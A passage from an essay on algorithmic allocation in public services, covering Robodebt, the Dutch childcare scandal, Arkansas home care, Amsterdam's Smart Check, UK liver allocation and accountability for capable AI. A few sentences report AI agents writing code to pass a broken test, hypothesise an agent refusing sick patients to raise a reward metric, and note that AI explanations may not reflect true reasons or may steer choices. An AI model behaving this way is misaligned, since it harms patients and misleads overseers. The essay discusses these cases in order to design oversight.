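| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt comes to A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring Mia's bill to A$6,435 even though she owes nothing.

Averaging can miss real overpayments too. If a man received the full benefit all year and hid a single payment of A$2,600, his average income would be only A$100 a fortnight, so the department would find no debt.

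Mia would have had no false debt if her employer had given the exact dates she worked, because the system often averaged earnings over the period the employer stated. But employers only had to name the financial year. An expert who advised the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, pointed out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

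The department had compared the same two sets of records for years without causing a scandal. Officers used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contact the people concerned and, if necessary, ask employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little staff time as possible, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It left its compliance team's phone number off them so that people would respond online.

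In 2015 trials of Australia's Robodebt scheme, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Some of the others had moved house since claiming benefits years earlier. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. The whole scheme reached more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government's statement, Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims.

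In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The law bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income in the same way as before. Newspapers were reporting false debts by December 2016, but the government continued until November 2019. Its most senior legal adviser had found aspects of the averaging unlawful two months earlier.

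The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. A further settlement in September 2025 brought the cost of redress to about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development and later became prime minister. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because their key admissions to the investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

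### A risk score and a harsh law in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays benefits to help parents afford childcare. It used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the claims with high scores but could not see why the model had scored them highly. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and that learning from its own results reinforced the pattern.

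The authority, not the model, determined how much a family had to repay. It interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €500 of the costs might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, regardless of the model's result for each parent.

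Many accounts don't separate these causes. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, for example, write that a self-learning system wrongly accused the families. But the law would still have ruined people, though different people, if the model had been neutral. With a fairer law, the parent in the example would have owed €500, although the biased model would still have singled out foreigners for checks. The model therefore mainly influenced who came under suspicion, while the law and the officials who applied it determined how much they lost.

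In *The Automated State*, the law professor Engstrom (2024) reports 20,000 wrongly accused families, while the journalist Heikkilä writes of tens of thousands of victims. Neither figure separates the families the model flagged from those officials pursued for other reasons. One mother Heikkilä interviewed spent nine years dealing with the consequences, including depression and the end of her relationship.

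In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not act on her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and stayed in office.

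### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for aides to help disabled people on low incomes wash, eat and move around at home. For about 17 years, nurses decided how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm. According to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017), a nurse went through 286 questions with each person, and the software used the answers to put that person in one of 23 tiers. The state had assigned each tier a weekly number of hours, from 6 to 81, and nurses could not move anyone to a different tier.

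The state said its aim was fairness, because officials thought nurses' decisions were open to favouritism. The federal government had also approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*. By May 2016, 47% of recipients had lost hours and 43% had gained some, according to the recipients' lawyers, who cited state data. These figures do not show how many of the new decisions, or of the nurses' earlier ones, were right.

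The seven people who sued in state court lost 43% of their hours on average. One of them, Louella Jones, has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis. Her hours fell from 40 a week to 19, and she testified that she had gone without food and sat in soiled clothing.

Some of the cuts came from faulty software. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and bedridden, lost 11 of her 46 weekly hours of care. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, worked through her answers himself in a 2016 federal trial and found that the software had put her in the wrong tier. The supplier had installed a version that left out diabetes, and Fries later estimated that this error had reduced care for about 19% of recipients. A separate coding mistake involving cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people. But correct software would still have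 cut many people's care, because the state chose how many hours each tier received.

Correction took years because the courts ruled mainly on whether the state had explained itself properly:

- In November 2016 a federal judge found that the state had not told Jacobs enough about why it was cutting her hours. He rejected her other claim, that the state lacked clear standards, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).
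- In May 2018 a state judge banned the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. A month before it took effect, the state had written to recipients that they would continue to receive the same services.
- The state brought the same method back within days under an emergency rule. The judge suspended the rule and held the state in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

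Arkansas had relied on the algorithm for less than three years when it was banned. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that officials then said they could no longer enrol people or reassess the 8,800 already in the programme. Kevin De Liban, the recipients' lawyer, replied that nurses could start making the decisions again.

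The state introduced a simpler system in 2019, but it classified 30% of recipients as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' legal team. Many lost their care before they could appeal. This time the lawyers sued officials personally, and the state settled for almost $500,000.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam knew about these dangers when it designed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to review. The city wanted to open fewer investigations, find real problems in a higher share of them, and have less bias than its staff showed. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as income, assets and housing, but not nationality or gender. Officials could see which data had led to a score. A high score only started a review, in which one employee checked the flag, another investigated and a third decided,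 according to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*.

The city first tried the model on recent applications without any consequences for the applicants. It then gave outside journalists the model's code and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
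|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with no problem | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on foreigners by the first three measures but harder on Dutch citizens by the last, because a flag against a Dutch citizen was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of the foreigners' applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch citizens'. When groups differ like this, making one measure equal generally makes another less equal. The difference between the groups could partly reflect the investigators' prejudices, since the model learned from their past decisions.

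Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that needless investigations would be spread evenly. It retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants whom investigators had found suspicious and to non-Western applicants whom they had cleared. This removed most of the gap between those groups but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

The city then used the retrained model on all new applications for a few months in 2023. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. Using the model also led to more investigations, but these were hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

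The extra investigations happened because investigators had labelled more than half of the applications in the training data as suspicious, while staff normally flagged only about 7%. Coglianese and Lai warn about this mismatch in their fourth precondition. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the new bias harder to explain.

Accounts differ on why the city ended the project in November 2023. A page on openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes the decision to the city council, which shared welfare recipients' concerns about bias and personal data. Lighthouse Reports attributes it to the pilot's poor results. The Lighthouse account is better supported because it uses figures from the city, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier numbers. Some critics would have objected even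 to a model that worked. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who informally advised the city, was shocked to hear that it planned to score every applicant.

Smart Check did not achieve its aims, but the city discovered this within months and ended the pilot. Because the model completely replaced screening by staff during the pilot, nobody could compare the two. The city would have learned more if staff had kept screening a random half of the applications.

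### A service that measurably helped

Engstrom argues that automation can both cause and correct errors, and that critics keep citing the same few disasters. Sierra Leone's tool for allocating medicines is a good example of automation that helped. Its trial found a 19% rise in patients' use of the allocated medicines.

Sierra Leone's government expanded the tool only after that trial. Australia also ran trials, but it launched Robodebt nationally without properly evaluating them. Mistakes also had different consequences. If the tool underestimates demand, a clinic may run short of a medicine, which can be serious, but patients don't have to prove the calculation wrong, as welfare recipients did under Robodebt.

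However, the tool does not decide whether a particular person qualifies for help. A government could run a closer test with records like those used by Australia's Robodebt, which searched only for people who had received too much. It could instead look for people who had received too little and pay them. A mistaken match would cost the government money, but nobody would get a false debt as long as the government did not later try to recover the payment.

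### Why the errors lasted so long

Robodebt sent as many letters in a week as officers had previously reviewed files in a year, and a large share of those letters relied on the same false assumption. The Arkansas coding mistakes were also repeated across many cases. Australia eventually cancelled the debts all at once, but someone first had to find the error and be willing to admit it.

Much of the work of finding the errors fell to the people affected. Raising a debt cost the Australian department almost nothing, but disproving one could require payslips from five years earlier. The department's own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. If the department had investigated further when people didn't respond, it would have avoided many false debts, but it would probably have lost much of the planned savings.

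Appeals corrected individual cases but left the rule in place. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the Robodebt scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions on social security so that other people could use them. De Liban says that in Arkansas only nine of the 196 people who appealed at one stage won, mostly on procedural grounds. It is hard to argue that a score is wrong without knowing how the software produced it. Agencies could make appeals more useful by automatically suspending any rule that a tribunal has rejected, say, five times.

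Some warnings came from people inside or close to these systems. Government lawyers in Australia and the Netherlands identified serious problems years before their governments acted. Fries says he advised Arkansas to phase in its changes and let staff adjust the results, but the state did neither.

### Would better AI have prevented this?

Defenders of AI have a strong argument that it could catch the technical errors. A current language model could detect that averaging contradicts the Australian law, or check whether the Arkansas software had left out diabetes. AI could also make averaging unnecessary. Australia used it to avoid paying officers to investigate hundreds of thousands of files. AI agents could contact employers and read old payslips at a much lower cost, which would take most of the burden of proof off recipients. They could also explain each decision and look for patterns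 in appeals.

That reply addresses the copied errors and, if the government chooses to use AI in this way, much of the problem with evidence and appeals, but not the warnings officials ignored or the harsh rules that worked as intended. A superintelligence that applied the Dutch repayment rule perfectly would have sent the same ruinous bills, perhaps to more families, because it would have found more small mistakes. In Arkansas, it could have measured each person's needs precisely but would still have been limited to the hours the state was willing to fund.

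More capable systems could also make some errors harder to find. Journalists and welfare groups could explain what was wrong with Robodebt because its averaging was simple arithmetic. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* points out that the reason an AI model gives for a decision may not be the one that produced it. An agency could still test such a model on cases with known answers, as Amsterdam did, but a person who received a wrong decision might have nothing specific to challenge.

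Ramos and Stojmenova Duh cite the three failures as reasons to reject the UAE's programme. The comparison is fair for decisions about benefits, but the UAE says it will exclude services that affect people's livelihoods. The failures are much weaker evidence against using AI to renew documents. They are also a biased sample, because the news rarely covers successful systems and misses harmful ones that nobody has discovered.

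Officials could also use capable AI to defend a bad scheme. In early 2017, as criticism of Robodebt grew, the Department of Social Services obtained an opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The opinion cited no legislation or court decisions. An AI could probably write a much more convincing opinion if asked for the best argument in favour of averaging. If officials asked it whether averaging was lawful, it would probably give much the same warning as the lawyers gave in 2014, and officials could ignore that warning too.

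## Who chooses what the system optimises

Lawmakers and officials were responsible for the Dutch repayment rule. Similarly, somebody has to write an optimiser's objective function, and whoever writes it decides whose interests count and by how much.

In the depot example, the best plan was 3 medicine loads and 1.5 food loads, with medicine valued at 5 and food at 4. If the planner raises the value of medicine to 7, that plan is worth 27, but 4 medicine loads and no food are worth 28, so the software stops sending food. It calculates correctly in both cases, and the people waiting for food lose out only because the planner changed the value of medicine.

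The change is also abrupt, because the plan stays the same for any medicine value between 2 and 6 and then switches. Officials who disagree over whether medicine is worth 3 or 5 would get the same plan either way, but the difference between 5.9 and 6.1 determines whether anyone gets food. Hardly anyone could say which of those two figures is right, so officials should look at the resulting plans before they settle on the values.

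### Purchases or needs

McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, imagines an economy in which machines do all the work, including the management. He thinks it should provide what people show they want by buying it. In simplified form, the objective is:

maximise p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the amount of product i that reaches consumers, and pᵢ is the price at which they buy exactly that amount. Goods that only industry uses, such as engines that go into cars, have no consumer price, so the calculation assigns them shadow prices. As at the depot, everything in the best plan then breaks even. McAllester points out that competing firms would end up in the same position. A central planner and a market of AI agents could therefore both pursue this objective, and choosing between them does not settle whether the objective is good.

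If 100 doses of a medicine sell at 1 each but 50 doses would sell at 3 each, a system that simply maximised revenue would halve the supply. McAllester's formula avoids this by valuing each small change at current prices, so that an extra dose always counts as a gain. He warns that other weaknesses may appear as the economy evolves. One could be advertising, since an AI that persuaded people to want its products more would score better without making anyone better off.

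McAllester compares purchases to votes and acknowledges that the rich get more of them. Suppose Ann can spend 1,000 a month and Ben 100, and each would give up a tenth of their budget for the last dose of a medicine. Ann offers 100 and Ben offers 10. The dose then counts as ten times as valuable if it goes to Ann, although both would make the same sacrifice. McAllester suggests that prices would reflect people's values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he leaves fairness out of his model.

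That is a large omission in a fully automated economy, because nobody earns a wage there. What people can spend depends on what they own and what the state pays them, so whoever sets the payments largely sets the weights in the objective function. Even equal payments would not give everyone an equal say. A woman who must spend half her payment on insulin has only half as many "votes" on everything else as someone who doesn't need it.

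In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue against using purchases to decide what the system optimises, because markets follow people's ability to pay and advertising heavily influences what people want. They propose using advanced AI to help allocate resources by need, through universal public services. The AI would draw up options that stay within environmental limits, and the public would debate them and vote.

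They also want to replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. A minimum for food would stop the depot from leaving out food altogether. But the depot may not be able to meet every minimum. If the minimums were three loads of medicine and two of food, it would need 26 truck-hours and 7 cold-storage places, but it has only 24 and 6, so somebody would still have to decide which minimum to miss.

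A bigger difficulty is who defines need. O'Neill and colleagues write that people do not always recognise what would improve their lives, and that advanced AI might understand their needs better than today's institutions do. Both claims may be true, but they give whoever defines need a reason to ignore what people ask for. Feeding America's old formula measured need in pounds of food, and the organisation offered potatoes to Idaho, a major potato-growing state. Voting is some protection, but less if the AI chooses what goes on the ballot. A majority might also vote against an expensive medicine that only a few people need.

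The two proposals suit different goods. Purchases are a good guide to who should get shoes or music, where tastes vary and going without does little harm, but a bad guide to who should get saline in a shortage. Most countries already mix the two approaches, and combining a basic income with guaranteed essentials would extend that mix. People who oppose allocating goods by ability to pay can still disagree about which criterion to use instead.

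### How the UK allocates donor livers

On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK's liver transplant list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donor organs. None of them can buy a place at the front. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the service considered for deciding who goes first. Each can pick a different person, as in this invented example:

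| | Expected survival without a transplant | Expected survival with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60 days | 900 days | 840 days |
| Patient B | 300 days | 1,500 days | 1,200 days |
| Patient C | 900 days | 1,700 days | 800 days |

Allocating by need gives the organ to A, who will die soonest. Allocating by "utility", meaning the most life from the organ, gives it to C. Allocating by benefit gives it to B, who gains the most time.

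Since March 2018, the UK has used transplant benefit to allocate livers from donors who died of brain injuries to most adult patients. The designers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulated allocation using each model alone and both together (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Allocating by benefit, which combines the two models, reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life across all patients, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*.

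According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the working group that designed the system for allocating donor livers was told to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. A group told to equalise waiting times, or to relieve the most suffering, might have recommended a different system.

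The software calculates a new score for every eligible patient each time a liver becomes available. It uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease, blood test results and, for liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, such as age, cause of death and diabetes. The score is the patient's expected survival with that liver minus their expected survival without a transplant.

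The formula does not rank every patient. The most urgent cases come first, and children have separate arrangements. When a liver reaches the main adult list, the software has a 10% chance of offering it to people with "variant syndromes", whose illness may be unbearable even if they are not the most likely to die. One such patient had an itch so severe that she could hardly sleep. The software ranks this group by waiting time, because a score that counts only days of life would rank them too low.

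### The complaint about age

The score counts only the first five years after a transplant. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 6 months without one and 12 years with one. A transplant would add 28 years to the younger patient's life and 11.5 to the older patient's. Within the first five years, however, the gains are only 3 and 4.5 years, so the older patient goes first.

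Seven patient groups objected to this in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that the designers lacked longer-term data, but said that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people and that more data now exist. They also asked for the score to include quality of life. One patient, who finally got a transplant at 27, had made plans for suicide while waiting.

The groups quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which used records from Edinburgh's transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on standard measures than those aged 25 to 49, but their typical predicted benefit from a transplant was 1,317 days, compared with 706. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same in both age groups, about 1,600 days. Nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without one, which was 263 days for the older patients and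 861 for the younger.

The complaint therefore combines a question of values, how many future years should count, with a question of fact, whether younger patients survive that much longer without a transplant. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data may distort the answer to the second. The older patients are in more urgent need if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the scheme would rank patients wrongly even by its own standard.

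The scheme's defenders can point out that early deaths on the waiting list fell after it began, and that death rates became more equal across age groups. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share has ranged from 6% to 12% since, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

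Officials have adjusted the score several times without changing its goal. They updated its statistical estimates in October 2022, after years of relying on models from 2014, and removed one input in May 2023. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared on the offer lists. The change took eight days to remove.

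A formal review in 2025 went further. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the review's draft recommended a score centred on need that would include quality of life and would not use unadjusted age. It also proposed an appeals process and a public tool for calculating scores. In December, Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored the study on age. Implementation may be slow, since PSC Support complains that some earlier changes had still not been made more than five years after officials agreed to them.

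PSC Support represents people with a bile-duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties, so its members would probably gain from these changes. Other patients would then wait longer, because the changes create no extra livers. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, a 2023 paper that favours benefit scores, acknowledges that there is no consensus on whether benefit should count at all.

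A similar dispute recently arose over heart transplants in the UK. Children were waiting five times as long as adults, partly because adults had priority for hearts from donors aged 16 or older. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority from the following week, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports. A better forecast of survival could have informed that decision, but it could not have determined how much a child's wait should count against an adult's.

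### When people work to the score

A measure often becomes less reliable once people are paid or judged by it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Transplant scores are vulnerable because doctors supply the data and want to help their own patients. In 2012, German investigators began to uncover cases of doctors falsifying records to move patients up the liver transplant list, for example by reporting dialysis that had never happened. The UK score also counts kidney support such as dialysis.

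People can change some inputs without lying. The UK score used to depend partly on whether a patient was in hospital, which a doctor could change by admitting them. Officials removed that input in 2023, which was a sensible precaution even if nobody had abused it.

People can also improve a performance measure by choosing whom to help. Suppose a transplant centre has 100 patients. Ninety have a 95% chance of surviving the first year after a transplant, and ten have a 60% chance. If the centre treats them all, it can expect to report 91.5% survival. If it turns away the ten sickest, it can expect to report 95%. But if those ten have a 20% chance of surviving the year without a transplant, four more of them would be expected to die that year than if the centre had treated them.

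The UK reduces this problem by judging its national scheme on survival from the day a patient joins the list, so patients who never get a liver still count. A centre could respond by keeping risky patients off the list, and officials would then have to track everyone referred for assessment.

Minimum standards can also distort priorities. A hospital that must see every patient within four hours has much more reason to hurry someone who has waited three hours and fifty minutes than someone who has already waited five hours.

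AI can help with enforcement, for instance by checking reported dialysis against the hospital's bills. But AI agents exploit faulty measures, as they did in Vaid's experiments when they wrote code to pass a broken test. An agent rewarded for a centre's survival rate might discover on its own that refusing sick patients raises that rate. A more capable agent would find such flaws faster, so auditors need some evidence that does not affect anyone's reward, such as a random sample of cases that independent doctors review in full.

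### Letting AI propose the rule

AI can also help people choose the objective. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had groups of four play an investment game. Players started with unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 4, while the other three have 2 each and put in both. The fund of 10 grows to 16, and three familiar rules divide it very differently:

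| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins put in | 1.9 | 4.7 |

The researchers trained an AI to design a rule that would win votes, using simulated players that imitated real ones. Its rule resembled the third, but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. When real people played under the different rules and voted, a majority preferred the AI's rule to each of the other three.

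Koster and colleagues decided that popularity was the goal, and the AI found a popular rule that they had not thought of. In a group with one rich player and three poorer ones, a rule can win by pleasing the three. The researchers recognised the danger of a majority overriding a minority, and said that their results did not support government by AI.

Tessler and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tried something closer to politics in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). More than 5,000 people in the UK took part, mostly in small groups. The method had four steps:

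1. Each person wrote an opinion on a public question.
2. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The group saw the statement with the most predicted support, and its members wrote criticisms.
4. The AI revised the statement, and the members voted.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. This advantage is modest but useful, especially as software can serve thousands of groups at once. But agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on an allocation, and nobody in the study lost a benefit or a place on a waiting list because of what the group said.

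Towns have since tried related tools on real plans. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's, and AI from Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarise the results. The participants were volunteers, so they may not have represented everyone, and local leaders still had to decide which ideas to pay for.

### What a superintelligence could and could not settle

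A superintelligence could make these choices much better informed. At the depot, with medicine valued at 7, it could calculate that guaranteeing one food load a day would displace two-thirds of a medicine load. For livers, it could identify which patients from the past decade would probably have lived or died if the score had counted ten years instead of five, or had given weight to pain. People often find it easier to judge such results than to choose an abstract weight.

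A superintelligence might also find ways to avoid a conflict. Surgeons can divide some donor livers, giving the smaller part to a child and the rest to an adult, and NHS Blood and Transplant requires centres to consider this for suitable donors. It might discover many more such arrangements, which everyone would have reason to welcome.

Sometimes no compromise exists, and a vote may not produce a clear answer either. Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a school or a bus service, and three equal groups rank them like this:

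| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Clinic | School | Bus |
| Group 2 | School | Bus | Clinic |
| Group 3 | Bus | Clinic | School |

Two groups prefer the clinic to the school, two prefer the school to the bus, and two prefer the bus to the clinic. If the town first votes between the clinic and the school, the clinic wins and then loses to the bus. If it first votes between the school and the bus, the school wins and then loses to the clinic. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. A superintelligence could predict every vote and still find no option that a majority prefers to both others.

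A superintelligence might also reason better about ethics. It might well notice inconsistencies and unfair effects that people miss, and people should listen to its arguments. But people with different values could accept all its predictions of how long patients will live and still disagree about how many of those years should count. Its ethical advice would also be harder to check than a survival forecast, which doctors can compare with what happens to patients. Even if its moral judgment were excellent, using that to justify imposing a rule would repeat what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of inferring authority from expertise.

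An AI that explains options well could also steer people towards the one it favours by leaving out an alternative or describing one group's losses more vividly than another's. A health service could guard against this by letting patient groups, doctors and critics each run the model with their own weights and publish the results. They would still disagree about who should get the next liver, but everyone could see how much of the disagreement came from the forecasts and how much from the weights.

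## Can people hold a more capable system to account?

Patient groups could challenge the UK's liver score because they knew how it worked and could see whom it favoured. A more capable system might rank patients by a method that no doctor or patient could follow, so people would need some other way to tell whether it was ranking patients properly.

The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between someone who acts and a forum, such as a court or a parliament, to which they must answer. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, sets out his three conditions:

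- **Information.** The forum can find out what the decision-maker did.
- **Debate.** It can make the decision-maker justify it.
- **Judgment.** It can impose consequences if the justification is not good enough.

None of these requires the forum to be as expert as the decision-maker, but all of them require it to understand something.

### How courts and legislatures oversee experts

Legislatures have long given power to people who know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in US administrative law, the rules by which Congress and the courts control federal agencies. Caputo is mainly concerned with AI that helps to regulate other AI, but the same rules could apply to an AI that allocates saline:

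| Rule for US agencies | What it could require of the AI |
|---|---|
| Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow | Lawmakers set the goal, such as the fewest deaths, and the limits of the AI's authority |
| Congress must be explicit if it wants an agency to settle a major question | The AI cannot decide on its own to stop supplying a whole region |
| The agency must give its true reasons, not ones it thought of afterwards | The AI's explanation must match what actually produced the allocation |
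| The agency must consider all the evidence, and courts take a "hard look" at its reasoning | The AI must keep the evidence it used and answer the evidence against its plan |
| The agency must publish proposed rules and consider comments from the public | Hospitals and patients can object to an allocation rule before it takes effect |

Courts can enforce most of these rules without matching the agency's expertise. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency doubted that the belts would work, but the judges could see without engineering expertise that it had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

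The rule about true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, point out that officials who ask an AI to justify a proposed safety standard may be unable to confirm that its answer reflects how it reached the proposal. People hide their motives too, but an official may leave emails or confide in a colleague. Caputo hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, will eventually reveal more about an AI's reasons than courts can learn about an official's, which could make the rule easier to enforce.

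One of Caputo's examples is the software "routers" that AI companies already use to decide how much computing power each user's request gets. If access to computing becomes essential to daily life, users may need enforceable rights to it, as they have for some public benefits.

### AI as a tool for overseers

Caputo's later article, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), argues that the old methods of oversight are becoming too complicated. The United States recently took three years to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and explained the decision in a 200-page preamble. Caputo calls the problem the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to solve technical problems, but the more expert governments become, the harder it is for outsiders to follow what they do. Supreme Court Justice John Paul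 Stevens once admitted that when he got "so confused", he would "go with the agency".

Caputo thinks AI could help by making government easier to understand. A person who was denied a disability benefit could receive a letter explaining which evidence was missing, instead of a standard form. Congressional staff could ask how an agency's conclusion would change if the agency gave more weight to future harm. Current AI systems can do much of this.

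Caputo also proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI in their decisions:

- Each important system would have a public dossier recording its purpose, data, test results, known faults and updates, and the officials responsible for it.
- An update that significantly changed the results would count as a change to the rule. If a new version sent more saline to large hospitals, for instance, the agency would have to announce and explain the change.
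- Courts would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the agency had audited its AI to a set standard and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw.

The third proposal gives judges something they can check, but it could also add paperwork. Caputo accepts that it will fail if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. The proposal looks promising for benefit claims, because one audit can cover a million similar decisions and its results can be compared with what careful officials would have decided.

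One-off decisions are harder to audit than repeated ones. Coglianese points out in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* that the US Environmental Protection Agency sets essentially one national standard for each pollutant, so nobody can test an AI's advice by counting how often such advice has been right. The overseers of an AI planner choosing between a steelworks and a railway would face the same difficulty.

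Caputo also argues that AI should not decide trade-offs between values, such as privacy against security, however well it performs, because those decisions need democratic authority. AI should show who would gain and lose from each option and leave the choice to people. Otherwise officials could use it for "values laundering", presenting a political choice as a neutral calculation. In Caputo's view, AI can help most with routine cases, such as whether an applicant meets the conditions for a benefit, and it can also help experts assemble the evidence for technical rules.

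This is the right limit, but it applies within routine cases too. A benefits system has to trade wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, and no evidence can settle how many wrongful payments are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal. Caputo would have agencies explain how they made such choices. An agency would also control the AI that explains its proposals to the public and could bias it in their favour, so Caputo suggests that an outside body check samples of the AI's explanations.

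### When overseers cannot follow the reasoning

All of this assumes that somebody can assess what the AI reveals. In the paper on superintelligent authority, Rost asks what happens when nobody can. A central bank meets Bovens's conditions in three separate ways: it publishes minutes, its head answers questions from legislators, and politicians choose the next head. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can still question the head. Rost argues that with a far more capable system, all three checks would weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's performance for themselves.

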